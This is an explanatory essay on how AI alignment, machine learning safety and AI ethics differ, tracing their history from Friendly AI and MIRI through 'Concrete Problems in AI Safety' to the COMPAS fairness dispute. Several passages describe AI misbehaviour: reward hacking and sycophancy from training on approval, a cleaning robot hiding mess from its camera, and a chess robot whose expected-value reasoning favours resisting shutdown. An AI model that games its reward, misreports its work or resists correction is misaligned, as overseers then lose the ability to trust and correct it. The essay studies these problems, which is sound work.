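# How AI alignment research differs from other machine learning safety work and from AI ethics

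## What alignment, machine learning safety and AI ethics each study

AI alignment research studies how to make an AI system pursue the goals, intentions or values that people want it to pursue. Machine learning safety is technical research on making learned systems dependable. AI ethics is research on the harms and injustices that AI systems cause in society, and on who is responsible for them. Researchers in all three fields test many of the same models and share much of their vocabulary, though "safe" or "harmful" may mean different things in different papers.

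A modern language model is a very large collection of numbers, which a training program adjusts until the model predicts the next word of existing text well. Developers then train it further towards a narrower objective, often a stand-in for human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. That score may measure something different from what the developers intended.

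### Four labels and their questions

Alignment research studies whether an AI system is aiming at the right thing. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) frames this as whether AI systems behave as humans intend, and notes that people use the word "alignment" for different targets. In the narrow sense, called intent alignment, the system tries to do what its operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. Value alignment is wider and requires the system to act in accordance with a person's or group's values, beyond following instructions. The difference matters in practice. Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, imagines a man whose AI assistant books a table at his wife's favourite restaurant for their anniversary by threatening the shift manager. The man gets the result he asked for, but whether the assistant was aligned depends on whether one judges the result or the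 method, and on whether he or society at large is the judge.

Robustness, the part of machine learning safety that people most often confuse with alignment, is a system's ability to keep performing well when its inputs are unusual, changed or hostile. A common cause of failure is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. Robustness does not ensure that a system has the right goal, since a model can stay fully competent in a new situation and pursue the wrong goal there (researchers call this goal misgeneralization).

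People working in AI ethics ask whom a system harms, who is accountable, and whether anyone should use it. Much of the field centres on fairness, accountability and transparency. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the field came out of older traditions of studying the social effects of algorithms and gained momentum once deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harm.

"AI safety" is the least precise of these labels. Some writers use it for preventing any harm from AI. Others use it only for preventing catastrophe, often meaning existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the safety tradition to concern about existential risk in the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. But many people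 who now describe their work as AI safety work on much smaller failures.

### An invented example: screening job applicants

Suppose a company receives several thousand applications for a few jobs. It buys a language model that reads each résumé, summarizes it for the recruiter and recommends whether to interview the applicant. The vendor trained the model on recruiters' ratings of earlier summaries. The example is invented, but each of the four people in the table below has real counterparts.

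| Who asks, and what | The failure | Standard for calling it a failure | Evidence that would show it | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness researcher: why does an odd file format break it? | The same qualifications get a different verdict in a two-column file | Irrelevant changes to the input should leave the decision alone | Score one résumé in several formats and count the reversals | Better file parsing; training on varied formats |
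| Fairness researcher: does it reject qualified women more often? | Equally qualified women get fewer interviews | Equal treatment, under a stated statistical or legal test | Swap names on identical résumés; compare rejection rates among qualified applicants | Changes to data, prompts or cut-offs; repeated audits |
| Alignment researcher: has training on approval produced persuasive summaries instead of accurate ones? | Recruiters like the summaries, which misstate the résumés | The developers' and recruiters' actual aim, an accurate summary | Track approval and accuracy separately, before and after training | A different training objective; help for raters in spotting errors |
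| Ethicist: should the company use it, and how can an applicant appeal? | People lose opportunities through a process they cannot see or contest | Rights, law and public justification | Find out who decides, what applicants hear and what happens to appeals | Notice, human review and a route of appeal, or no deployment |

A lack of robustness can change which job candidate a language model prefers. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created 102 fictional candidates across 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each one's résumé: with bullet points, with padding, in paragraphs, in AI-polished prose, and with the scrambled ordering that file conversion can cause. An automatic check removed any version that changed the facts. The models scored each résumé separately, and Chen and Xiao then compared candidates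 in pairs. Changing only the presentation reversed between 28.5% and 45.6% of the comparisons, depending on the model. These were small open models, well behind the best of 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to stronger ones.

A system can also give stable verdicts that are often wrong. In the same test, two old-fashioned keyword matchers reversed only about 4% and 5% of comparisons, partly because the rewrites kept many of the key phrases, yet they placed the stronger candidate first less than half the time. The most accurate language model placed the stronger candidate first 78% of the time but reversed 29.6% of its comparisons. A reversal can correct a mistake, but a robustness researcher still objects to it because the verdict changed for no good reason.

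The remedy is often plain engineering. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs*, found that roughly a fifth of résumés use multi-column layouts that break the normal reading order. They trained an image-recognition model on about 500 marked-up résumés to find the blocks on the page. Software then puts the text in a sensible order before any language model reads it, and none of this requires deciding what makes a good employee.

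The fairness researcher cares about how the errors fall across groups, not about the format. The standard experiment sends out identical résumés under different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran it with more than 48,000 male–female pairs per model, matched to real American job postings, and asked each model for a one-word decision on whether to call the candidate. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Of twelve newer models, ten favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and two showed no gap. So the invented researcher's suspicion would have been right about the 2023 model, but most of the later ones had the opposite bias. Gao and colleagues consider bias in either direction unacceptable.

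Results vary with the set-up. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 résumés and found little or no bias linked to names that signal race, ethnicity or caste. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same name swap to test for gender bias and examines whether rewording the model's instructions reduces it. Fairness researchers also have to say which statistical definition of "fair" they are using, since there are several and they can conflict.

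The alignment researcher starts from the training objective. The vendor wanted accurate summaries, but recruiters' approval was easier to collect, and a busy recruiter may approve a confident paragraph without opening the résumé. When a model exploits such a gap to score highly in ways the designers did not want, researchers call it reward hacking.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training of this kind makes a bad habit worse. Their own subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their central result covers any behaviour that one can measure in an output. In the set-up they study, training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Let g equal 1 if a summary misstates the résumé and 0 if it does not, let r be the reward, and let β stand for how hard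 training pushes. For gentle training,

change in the rate of misstatement ≈ β × Cov(g, r),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, taken over the outputs of the original model. In words: misstatements become more common if the summaries containing them already earn more approval, on average, than the accurate ones. This gives the alignment researcher something to check before training begins. Have the untrained screener write many summaries, mark the false ones, and compare average scores. If the false ones come out ahead, the fault lies in the objective, and more training towards the same objective will make it worse. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward. The hiring equivalent would be a penalty for claims that the résumé does not support.

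It is harder to say how often this happens in practice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions or its computer programs. After RLHF, the judges' approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points while correctness barely moved, which looked like the failure in the table. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the scoring model in the reading task never saw the story. The model under training usually saw too little of it to work out the answer, so it could only learn to sound right. When they re-ran one of the three set-ups with the full text, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part with human judges,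 and they accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. The 2024 experiment is therefore poor evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary training. For the same reason, the screener's vendor should first make sure that whoever or whatever rates the summaries can see the résumés.

An ethicist could accept that a system does well on all three counts and still object to it. Baum defines a safe system as one that resists harmful malfunction in its foreseeable and intended uses, and points out that such a system can serve an appalling purpose. Software that terrorists commission to attack power and water systems is safe by this definition if it works exactly as designed, but it is plainly unethical. Hiring software that reliably screens out likely union members would be a milder example. An ethicist could also object to how widely a system is used. An applicant whom one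 employer's software wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere, but that won't help if every employer has bought the same software. Tests of a single system will not reveal this problem.

Ethicists who study appeals again need technical evidence. Roy and colleagues found that the reasons models gave often did not match their decisions. A rejected applicant who receives such a reason may use an appeal to dispute something that did not affect the outcome. The usual remedies are institutional, and the law has already acted on some of them. Gao and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as "high risk", that New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large supplier of screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination.

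### One fault under two questions

Each row of the table covers a different question, but a single fault can fall under two rows. To use invented figures for the two-column résumé example, suppose 30% of qualified women and 10% of equally qualified men use that layout. The screener recommends 80% of qualified applicants when it reads the file properly and 40% when it scrambles the columns. It will then recommend 76% of the men and 68% of the women. A robustness researcher would study the parsing bug, and a fairness researcher would study the eight-point gap it produces.

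They might not find it with the same test, though. Swapping the names on identical résumés would show no gap, because the layout stays the same in both copies. They also might not repair it in the same way. Lowering the cut-off for women could close the gap between the averages but leave every applicant with a two-column résumé, male or female, at the same disadvantage as before. A better parser removes both problems here, but only because the fault started with the parser.

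The misleading summary also concerns both alignment researchers and ethicists. To an alignment researcher, it shows that the objective was wrong. An ethicist is concerned that it is a false statement about a person, who will probably never see it. Retraining the model may satisfy the alignment researcher, but it does nothing for the people already turned down.

### Labels that changed their meaning

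The names of these fields have not always covered the same questions. The clearest recent example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments initiated at a summit in 2023. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and left the broader concerns to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel. The screener's treatment of women therefore fell within the report's scope in 2025 but not in 2026, while unreliable behaviour remained in scope.

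Writers also disagree about which field contains the other. Most lists of machine learning safety problems include alignment as one item. Baum instead treats safety as one of several aims that a system might be aligned with, alongside legality, ethics and the user's intent. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) places neither field inside the other. It argues that meeting the maker's intent is a system requirement and safety is a separate property, so alignment should not count as part of safety. The disagreement matters in practice because, if doing what the vendor intended is enough to make a screener "safe", the vendor can call it safe before anyone has checked how it affects applicants.

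Even consensus documents leave the definition of alignment unsettled. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a set of research priorities that more than a hundred participants discussed in May of that year, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. It also notes that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour and that different authors use definitions that are not equivalent. Readers therefore need to know who claimed that alignment is or is not part of AI safety or AI ethics, and when, before they can judge the claim. The boundaries are easiest to follow period by period, beginning in the early 2000s, when people worried about the goals of future machines did not yet call their subject alignment.

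## Friendly AI, machine ethics and the naming of alignment, 2000 to 2016

### Friendly AI and machine ethics

In the early 2000s the subject was called "Friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build advanced AI safely. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), the institute later stopped trying to build such a system and worked on its dangers instead. In 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

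In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) applied the term "Friendly AI" to any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Such an AI should benefit people and not harm them, and should continue to do so after improving itself far beyond human ability. The second condition is harder to meet because it excludes any safeguard that relies on the AI being slow-witted or misinformed, which would fail once the AI improved. Yudkowsky also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

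In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a friendly AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and only where people's improved wishes agree. Burden and colleagues point out that he never settled how much agreement this requires, and they read the idea as more of a design philosophy than a blueprint.

Machine ethics developed separately a few years later, among philosophers and computer scientists who were thinking about household robots, driverless vehicles and armed drones. It dealt with how machines should behave, whereas older work on computer ethics dealt with how people should use them. The more ambitious researchers wanted machines that could work out for themselves how to behave. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, published in Philosophy Now, the philosopher James Moor distinguishes "implicit" ethical agents, whose designers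 have built in safe reactions, from "explicit" ones, which act on ethical knowledge of their own. A cash machine that cannot short-change a customer would be an implicit agent.

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted the explicit kind. A machine that can cite the principle behind its decision can justify the decision, they argued, and can apply the principle where its programmers foresaw nothing. They noted that the simplest version of utilitarianism is already close to being a program. For each action open to it, the machine computes

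total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability),

where the sum runs over everyone affected and intensity lies between −2 and 2. It then picks the action with the highest total. Suppose a care robot is deciding whether to wake a patient for a pill. With invented numbers, the lost sleep might count as −1 × 0.1 days × 1, and the pain avoided as 2 × 1 day × 0.3. The total is 0.5, against zero for doing nothing, so the robot wakes the patient.

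The Andersons preferred a theory with several duties, because a sum of this sort can sacrifice one person for the comfort of many. In such a theory a stronger duty can override a weaker one, so it needs a rule for resolving conflicts. Their program inferred a rule from medical cases with agreed right answers. The rule was that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if the refusal is not fully autonomous and the patient stands to suffer harm or lose a great deal of benefit.

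Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009) is the best-known survey of machine ethics. According to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they asked only for "functional morality", meaning that a machine monitors its conduct in light of possible harms and duties, whether or not it is conscious. Programmers could write ethical rules into the machine (top-down), let it learn ethics itself (bottom-up), or combine the two. Vishwanath and Slavkovik, in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, give the usual reason for combining them: rules cannot cover every case, and nobody controls what a machine learns. Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* describes the work up to then as mostly philosophical reflection, with a few experiments.

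People in the Friendly AI camp thought this literature had missed the hard part. Bayesian Investor's review, *Moral Machines* (2009), called Wallach and Allen complacent about superhuman AI. *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) made the complaint precise by listing four assumptions. Machine ethicists assumed that a machine cannot rewrite itself, and that people will stay more powerful than it and can therefore bargain for its cooperation. They also assumed that tests take place in conditions much like those of actual use, and that designs improve gradually, with people watching at each step. These assumptions are reasonable for a care robot, but a system more capable than its makers could violate all four. A motive that produced good conduct in the laboratory might then produce catastrophic behavior.

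### Two premises: orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Shulman and colleagues described a different problem from the Andersons'. Showing that it was real required arguments that a very capable machine could have bad goals and that those goals would make it dangerous.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A planner with this skill looks for the actions that best serve its goal, and it searches the same way whatever the goal is. A superintelligent machine might therefore have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on one beach. Bostrom allows for exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple system cannot have a very complicated goal, and a mind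 with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom argues that a machine could be highly intelligent without acting morally. In 2008, the AI researcher Mark Waser had argued something close to the opposing view, that a truly intelligent being would see what is right and do it. He called ethics an "attractor in the space of intelligent behavior". Bostrom can appeal to David Hume, who held that no belief moves anyone to act without an accompanying desire, but his argument does not require Hume to be right. A machine might have standing desires strong enough to override any moral belief, or it might be superb at planning and never form the relevant moral beliefs. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man could be an excellent planner even if we call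 him irrational.

This answers the objection, though partly because Bostrom defines intelligence in a way that excludes moral insight. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and he says it does not show how easy any particular one would be to build. Predicting trouble requires a further claim, which he makes almost in passing, that a machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi is probably easier to build than one with human values.

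In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, the MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give a more everyday example of knowing a purpose without sharing it. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet they use contraceptives without qualms. Likewise, a machine might work out exactly what its makers intended and have no motive to do it. This is a difficulty for machine ethics, because a program could answer every one of the Andersons' medical cases correctly, with reasons, and still be pursuing something else.

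The second premise concerns what a machine with an arbitrary goal would do. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot that only plays chess:

- A robot that someone has switched off wins no more games, so by its own measure almost any plan that keeps it running beats one that lets it stop.
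- A robot reprogrammed to play draughts also wins no more games of chess, so it has reason to protect its goal from change.
- More computers and more energy mean more and better chess. The goal contains nothing about the people who own the computers.

No step assumes malice or an instinct for survival. Invented numbers can illustrate the first step. If the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, and resisting shutdown would take the time of 10 games and has a one in ten chance of working, then resisting gains it an expected 0.1 × 1,000 − 10 = 90 games, compared with none for complying.

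Bostrom generalized this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims help with so wide a range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists preserving oneself, keeping one's goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because people with very different aims all have reason to fill in a tax return, though nobody has a drive to do so. He is also more open than Omohundro about the conditions. The goal must extend some way into the future. An agent may have good reason to change its own goals, for instance to make a promise that others can trust, and an agent among equally strong rivals may find expansion not worthwhile.

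A modest goal offers less protection than it appears to. A machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could use unlimited resources to check that there are 32, if its goals give it no reason to limit the checking. Good behaviour offers little reassurance either, since a machine that cooperates because cooperation serves its goals will stop when it no longer does.

In treating an AI as a maximizer, Omohundro relied heavily on a theorem from economics, according to which an agent must act as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) or else be open to exploitation. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving between the three and wasting money on petrol. Omohundro thought a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would remove such faults. Bostrom doubts that it always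 would, because an agent loses little by having inconsistent beliefs if it never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them. Burden and colleagues go further, arguing that human beings, the most generally intelligent creatures known, do not obviously maximize anything.

The objection weakens the more extreme forecasts, such as a machine that expands through space without limit. It has less force against the chess robot example, which requires only that the robot have a goal that lasts beyond today and be able to predict that being switched off would keep it from achieving that goal.

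Designers cannot easily make a machine accept shutdown by rewarding it for doing so. Burden and colleagues summarize a result by Soares and others about a machine with an off switch. If the machine assigns shutdown a low value, it has reason to resist, and if it assigns shutdown a high value, it has reason to provoke people into pressing the button. If it is exactly indifferent, it may gamble recklessly, because shutdown would cancel its losses. MIRI called a system's disposition to let people correct it "corrigibility", and in 2014 Soares and Fallenstein still had no satisfactory way to specify it.

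### Yampolskiy's case for safety engineering

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, accepted the danger but wanted to drop ethics from the response. He argued that moral norms differ between societies, so no "correct" code could satisfy all of humanity. Even a machine whose moral conduct passed for a human's, he argued, would sometimes behave as badly as humans do. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (Yampolskiy, 2013) instead proposed a new field of computer science to produce safe and law-abiding machines.

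One of his methods was to confine a superintelligent system in sealed hardware and ask it only questions that a person could answer unaided, given time. In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, equally likely to work and each needing three years to test, and asks the machine which to try first. The answer is a single bit, which leaves very little room for a hidden message, and the worst outcome is a three-year delay that the scientist already risked. For systems that redesign themselves, he set a "grand challenge" that every generation should produce a proof of its own safety for outsiders to check. He also wanted review boards with the power to stop research into general AI altogether.

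Yampolskiy's criticism of machine ethics was fair to much of the literature, which did debate whether robots should follow Kantian ethics. But his alternative still leaves the problem of choosing what to require, because a proof of safety shows only that a system meets a written requirement. Requiring a machine to be "law-abiding" has the same difficulty, because a machine looking for loopholes can obey a law to the letter. In another version of the argument, written with Joshua Fox, Yampolskiy argued against merely constraining an AI's behaviour and called for systems that provably keep human-friendly values. This proposal is very close to Friendly AI, though it was presented as safety engineering.

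Vishwanath and Slavkovik compared machine ethics with AI alignment in 2025. They found that machine ethicists were still building ethical theories into machines, while alignment researchers mostly drew on human consensus and political philosophy because ethical theorists disagree. They judged that neither group was closer to securing ethical behaviour.

### How "alignment" got its name

The thought behind the word is old. Vishwanath and Slavkovik trace it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure of the purpose they put into it. The word itself came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, who wrote of "the value alignment problem" in an essay of November 2014. (A conference paper of 2002 had already used "value alignment" for software agents.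 Hardly anyone cited it, and whether Russell had it in mind is unclear.)

One person close to MIRI has since recalled that the institute coordinated with Russell to introduce "AI alignment" as a more neutral term than "Friendly AI". "Friendly AI" had always meant the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe and possible to direct, but it sounded like a project for giving machines nice values. The same reasoning probably explains why "value" was dropped from Russell's phrase. This participant also admits that the coordination failed, because Russell and later Paul Christiano used "alignment" to mean something different. Another account from someone close to MIRI dates Yudkowsky's adoption of the term to 2015.

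The documents support most of this account, though the claim that the institute wanted a neutral tone relies only on memory. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*, dated 23 December 2014, announces the agenda by Soares and Fallenstein with "Aligning" already in its title, so the institute was using Russell's word within weeks, before the date given for Yudkowsky. The agenda also shows how broad the term was. Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", and they divide the work into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, making it tolerate its programmers' mistakes, and specifying good goals. Only one of their six research topics, value learning, concerns what the machine should value. Four concern the reliable pursuit of any goal, including how an agent should reason about a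 world that contains the agent itself.

What MIRI meant by "alignment" also changed almost at once, which the documents show but the recollections leave out. In *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (January 2016), Soares compared AI to a Moon rocket. Safety engineers keep the rocket from exploding. Target selection is choosing where to land, which he left largely to moral philosophers. Alignment is plotting a course to the chosen target, whatever it is. He thought a large share of alignment research would be complete if researchers could program an immensely powerful computer to reliably produce as much diamond as possible. By the 2014 definition, a machine that reliably covered the Earth in diamond would not be aligned, because its goal is not beneficial.

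Soares's division is an early version of distinctions that people have argued over since. He assigned safety engineers the work of making software interpretable and helping it fail gracefully on hostile inputs, which is close to what machine learning researchers would call robustness and monitoring. He left the ethics to other people. He described alignment as a neglected area of theory, at a stage he compared to inventing calculus.

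In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor and colleagues (2016) extended the term "alignment" to systems that learn from data. They set out eight research areas, some on specifying what people value and others on limiting the damage from a faulty objective. They conceded that the line between these two groups is blurry, because people also value avoiding catastrophe.

### The open letter of 2015

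An open letter helped the term "alignment" spread beyond the small institute that had been using it. The Future of Life Institute, a new charity, published the letter in January 2015, calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many leading AI researchers. The letter was short, but a longer document by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark set out research priorities in detail.

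"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" lists four topics under computer science. Verification is about whether the engineers built the system correctly, validity about whether it was the right system to build, security about keeping intruders from manipulating it, and control about whether people can still correct it once it is running. The document also covers unemployment, liability for driverless cars and machine ethics, so in early 2015 a single agenda still included both technical safety and ethics.

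Russell and his co-authors made the difference between verification and validity exact. A proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ", and there are two ways for a system with a flawless proof to go wrong. The assumption φ may be false in the real world. Or ψ may be the wrong thing to require. Their example of the latter is a robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container onto the floor and picks up the same dirt again. What the owner wanted was a clean floor. A false φ is roughly what robustness researchers study under the name of distribution shift, and a wrong ψ is the core of alignment. (It is also where Yampolskiy's proofs of safety would have run into trouble.)

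The best-known dissent came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In March 2015 he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He saw no realistic path from the software of the day to a sentient machine, and thought talk of evil robots distracted people from the effect of automation on jobs. This was an early form of what critics now call the distraction argument, that concern about future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms.

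Russell replied in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) with a different analogy. He compared AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what anyone will breathe on arrival, since the AI industry was already spending heavily to get there. He also denied that the risk depended on evil or sentience, and he was plainly right, because Omohundro's chess robot has neither. Soares and Fallenstein had already argued that it would be unwise to leave all the theory to the last minute.

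Ng's point about timing was the stronger one. He might have replied to Russell that one cannot design the air supply before designing the ship. In 2015 it was hard to know whether theory written for machines that nobody could yet describe would help the people who eventually built them.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

One answer was to study machines that people could already build. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that designers did not intend, and said that people could discuss them productively without invoking superintelligence. Their running example was an office cleaning robot.

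| Problem | What the cleaning robot does | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route | Wrong objective: nobody mentioned the vase |
| Reward hacking | Covers up a mess, or its own camera, so that it sees no mess | Wrong objective: the score measures visible mess |
| Scalable oversight | Cannot ask its owner about every object before throwing it away | Weak supervision: the owner could judge each case but has no time |
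| Safe exploration | Tries out mopping techniques and puts a wet mop in a socket | Unreliable behaviour while learning |
| Distribution shift | Uses office habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | Unreliable behaviour in new surroundings |

The right-hand column follows the paper's own sorting. The two wrong objectives are versions of ψ, and the factory floor is a case of φ. Oversight fits neither, because the owner knows that sweet wrappers should be thrown away and mobile phones kept, but can check only a few of the robot's choices. The robot has to learn the rest from limited evidence.

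"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) restated much of MIRI's list in more practical terms. Omohundro had warned in 2008 that a chess robot told to maximize its internal count of wins could simply raise the count, and he thought the solution was to define the goal in terms of the world. Soares and Fallenstein showed why that is hard. A learning machine receives only observations, and it has to find "diamond" or "clean floor" somewhere in its own model of what causes them. They had also asked how to limit a machine's impact on the world when its own memory chips are part of the world. The 2016 paper took up that problem as side effects. Amodei and colleagues noted that a robot penalized for every departure from a room's original state will try to stop everyone else from changing the room too. It is better to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing,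 but this still requires a definition of "nothing".

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was new in grouping reward hacking with safe exploration and distribution shift. The latter two already had their own literatures in machine learning, written by people with no interest in superintelligence. The paper mentioned fairness, privacy and deliberate abuse as separate matters. As a result, "AI safety" now included reliability engineering but largely excluded the ethics of AI.

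David Krueger, in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, thinks the broadening was deliberate. He counts himself among the researchers concerned about extinction, and writes that they adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make that concern respectable, by letting the term include things like self-driving cars that do not crash. He cites the 2016 paper as an example. The broader meaning caught on, but this later became a problem. When Krueger joined the British government's AI Security Institute as a research director, his fellow director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher. Others had promoted that narrower term to undo the dilution of "AI safety".

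Krueger offers this as his own view of people's motives, and the published record can support only part of it. The phrase is older than he suggests. Yampolskiy used "AI safety research" in his 2013 chapter, where it referred to superintelligence. The range of things it covered changed around 2015. The 2016 paper's remark about extreme scenarios fits a strategy of seeking respectability, but it fits equally well with a belief that small, testable problems make better science, and several of the authors may have had both motives.

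Krueger also objects to the habit of dividing the field into "short-term" and "long-term" safety. This division grouped fairness and accountability with car crashes, although almost entirely separate groups of people worked on them. It also assumed, as Ng did, that the existential risk was far away. "Alignment" meanwhile referred specifically to the worry about superintelligence, until Christiano narrowed it to what a system is trying to do and language model developers later broadened it again.

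In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited", a 2020 workshop paper, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe examined how well the 2016 paper's vocabulary explained real incidents involving deployed AI. It described a range of the failures, but it treats an accident as a departure from what the designer intended. Raji and Dobbe argued that understanding why systems and their safeguards fail requires a "sociotechnical" analysis, which also studies the people and institutions around them.

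The death of Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 shows the difference. An Uber test car hit her in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road. American crash investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. In the terms used in 2016, this was distribution shift, or perhaps a poor specification. The investigators also found that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, had cut the test crew from two people to one, and had poorly supervised the remaining operator, who was looking at her phone. Either a better-trained classifier or a second person in the car might well have saved Herzberg, but no entry in the table above would have led anyone to consider adding the second person.

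## Fairness, accountability and transparency become a field, 2016 to 2020

Much of the work that became AI ethics started from cases where a system already in use did roughly what its maker promised and still harmed people who had no say in it, unlike Uber's test car, which failed to do something its designers wanted. The most influential of these cases concerned a risk score in American courts.

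### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, software from the company Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whether to hold people in jail before trial. In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica compared the scores of about 7,200 defendants there with their records over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and a new arrest in that period as reoffending.

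| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the scores' mistakes, reporting that among people who were never arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that the scores were equally predictive for both groups, because a higher-risk score was about as likely to be correct for a Black defendant as for a white one. ProPublica's own figures, 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, roughly support this.

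*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in assembling the records had inflated the overall reoffending rate in ProPublica's data from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes how often a high score proves right, but has little effect on the error rates that ProPublica complained about. The correction therefore doesn't undermine ProPublica's accusation, though the 51% and 39% in the table are probably too high.

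Secrecy was another complaint. Northpointe derived its scores from 137 questions, which defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. According to ProPublica, the company disclosed that education and employment were among the factors but did not disclose the calculations. Defendants could see their scores but could not check them. The case raised all three concerns that later gave the field its name: whether the scores were fair, who was accountable for them, and whether anyone outside the company could see how they worked.

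### The arithmetic behind the dispute

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that Northpointe and ProPublica could both be right, and that with these groups they more or less had to be. Four quantities describe how a tool that flags people as high-risk performs on a group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. Northpointe's defence was that this was about equal.
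- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who do reoffend but whom the tool fails to flag.

One equation ties them together:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR).

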